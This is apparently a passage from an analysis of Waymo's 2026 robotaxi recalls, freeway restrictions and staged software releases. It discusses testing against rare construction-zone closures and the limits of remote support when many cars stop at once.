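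A better first stage would look for the rare conditions instead of waiting for them. Road agencies announce many closures in advance, so construction zones are easy to find. Waymo could send a few cars with safety drivers past as many of these zones as possible, and count the closures they handle correctly instead of the days they drive. Deep floodwater is harder to arrange on a public road, so Waymo would have to rely more on simulation and closed-course tests.

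### How well the restrictions worked

Restrictions gave protection before any repair existed. Waymo limited driving near possible floods on the day of the first listed event, when it had no permanent fix. In May, it restricted freeway driving four weeks before it began sending out new software.

But the restrictions differed in how much they relied on predicting the hazard. Keeping cars off freeways entirely prevents them from entering any closed freeway lane, while avoiding only the closures Waymo knows about leaves them exposed to unexpected ones.

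The narrower limits seem to have failed repeatedly. After the Phoenix events, Waymo improved how its cars responded to freeway closures, but seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Three more entries followed three days after the software change of 6 November. The flood limits may have failed too. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The pause came after the limits of 20 April, although some of those streets may not have been the faster roads that the limits were meant to cover.

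These cases favour starting with a broad restriction and narrowing it as evidence comes in. Waymo mostly did the opposite, moving from narrow limits to a complete halt. A broad restriction disrupts service more. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, losing freeways can change a car's routes, the length of its rides and how its prices compare with those of other taxi services. A freeway pause also moves more driving onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians, so the operator should check whether injuries rise there.

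Regulators can use restrictions too. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV limit part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker. This allowed the DMV to ban Waymo from freeways but leave its cars on other streets, where the software had a different record. The ban has no end date, and the DMV will consider lifting it only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

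### Releasing the repair

Waymo has taken between two and about seven weeks to deliver some of its repairs.

| Fault | Repair sent to cars | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, recalled February 2024 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 23 days |
| Freeway construction zones | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 13 days |
| Police hand signals | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | About 7 weeks |

Waymo's hand-signal recall, filed on the same day as its closed-lane recall, followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a car that stopped when a police officer signalled. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The software should have kept the stop instruction in force until someone cancelled it.

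Slow delivery carried different risks in the two 2026 cases. While Waymo was sending out the freeway repair, it could keep unrepaired cars off the freeways, so the wait didn't expose road workers there to them. The published accounts of the hand-signal fault mention no interim limit. If there was none, each extra week left some cars driving with the fault. Restricting unrepaired cars can therefore make a careful, staged repair much safer.

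The accounts of these repairs give start and end dates but no cohort sizes or gates, so it isn't clear how carefully Waymo staged them. A release may take seven weeks only because the cars have to return to their depots first.

The larger problem is knowing whether a repair works. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the repair of late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the repair, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The freeway repair may also have been incomplete. The last car received it on 29 June, but the events in the November recall begin in October. Waymo has described the two faults in slightly different terms, so the causes may differ, but workers behind the cones faced the same danger.

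A summer without incidents was therefore weak evidence that the June repair had worked. If a small cohort is unlikely to encounter the conditions that reveal a fault before a repair, it is just as unlikely to encounter them afterward, so it may have no incidents even if the fault remains.

### Whether Waymo expanded to freeways too quickly

The expansion itself could also be to blame for these cases. On this view, Waymo shouldn't have let driverless cars onto freeways until they could handle construction zones, and no method of releasing software would have made up for allowing them there too early.

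Regulators had an early warning. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024 after reports of crashes and traffic violations, and noted that the cars seemed to have trouble entering construction zones, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. NHTSA mainly looked at collisions with gates, chains and similar objects, and Waymo updated its software before the investigation closed. But Waymo knew construction zones had caused problems when it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

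The publicly known stages of Waymo's rollout look fairly cautious. Dent describes freeway trips with safety drivers, then driverless trips for employees in Phoenix from 2024, and finally rides for paying customers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's broader process starts with closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads. By November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 markets.

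Waymo reports no injuries or collisions in the autumn closed-lane events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But construction zones make up a tiny share of all driving, so the overall crash rate could fall while the risk to road workers rose.

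The evidence that the original launch was too fast is therefore mixed. More than a year of employee trips is a long stage, but its value as a test depends on how many closures the cars encountered, which Waymo hasn't published. Outsiders also can't see how Waymo's release reviewers judged the risk from construction zones.

The case that Waymo returned to freeways too quickly is stronger. Seven more cars entered closed lanes within a month of the Phoenix events. In June, Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after it started sending out the repair and four days before the last car had it. The scope of freeway service may also have grown. In June, only cars with the fifth-generation driving system could use freeways without a driver, but the closed-lane recall in November also covered the sixth generation. If sixth-generation cars had joined freeway service in the meantime, Waymo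 was adding a new configuration while still learning whether the repair worked.

A gate based on closures would have made the decision easier to judge. By the rule of three, 300 closures without a wrong entry would give a 95% upper limit of about 1% per closure. For a fleet passing 200 closures a night, that limit is about two wrong entries a night, so 300 closures would be enough for more trials with safety drivers but not for full service. With 3,000 closures, the limit would fall to about one wrong entry every five nights, which may still be too many where people are working on foot.

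Waymo can collect some of this evidence during the ban because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This returns freeway driving to an earlier stage of the rollout, where a person can correct a mistake before the car reaches the workers.

### When many robotaxis stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. CBS News also lists traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, another evening when many cars faced unusual conditions at once.

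Staging an update by vehicle gives little protection against failures caused by many cars asking for help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If all 20 cars in a first cohort ask for help together, the last one gets an answer within 20 seconds. If 900 cars with the same software ask at once, the last one waits 15 minutes. The first cohort could pass every test without revealing this delay.

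Keeping half the fleet on the old version wouldn't help either, because those cars would wait in the same queue for support staff. The fault may not come from an update, since a fleet can outgrow its support team just by adding cars, as Waymo's did when it grew from a few hundred cars to several thousand.

Like a shared map server, remote support needs its own load test. The operator can also limit how many cars enter an area where the traffic lights are out, or notify all the cars of the power cut so that they don't each have to request help. Each car also needs a safe way to get out of traffic if remote support doesn't respond.

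Waymo's June repair makes this more pressing on freeways, because part of it lets remote staff do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone. That should help when only one car does so. But seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and if that many did so within a few minutes, each would need someone's attention while people were working nearby.
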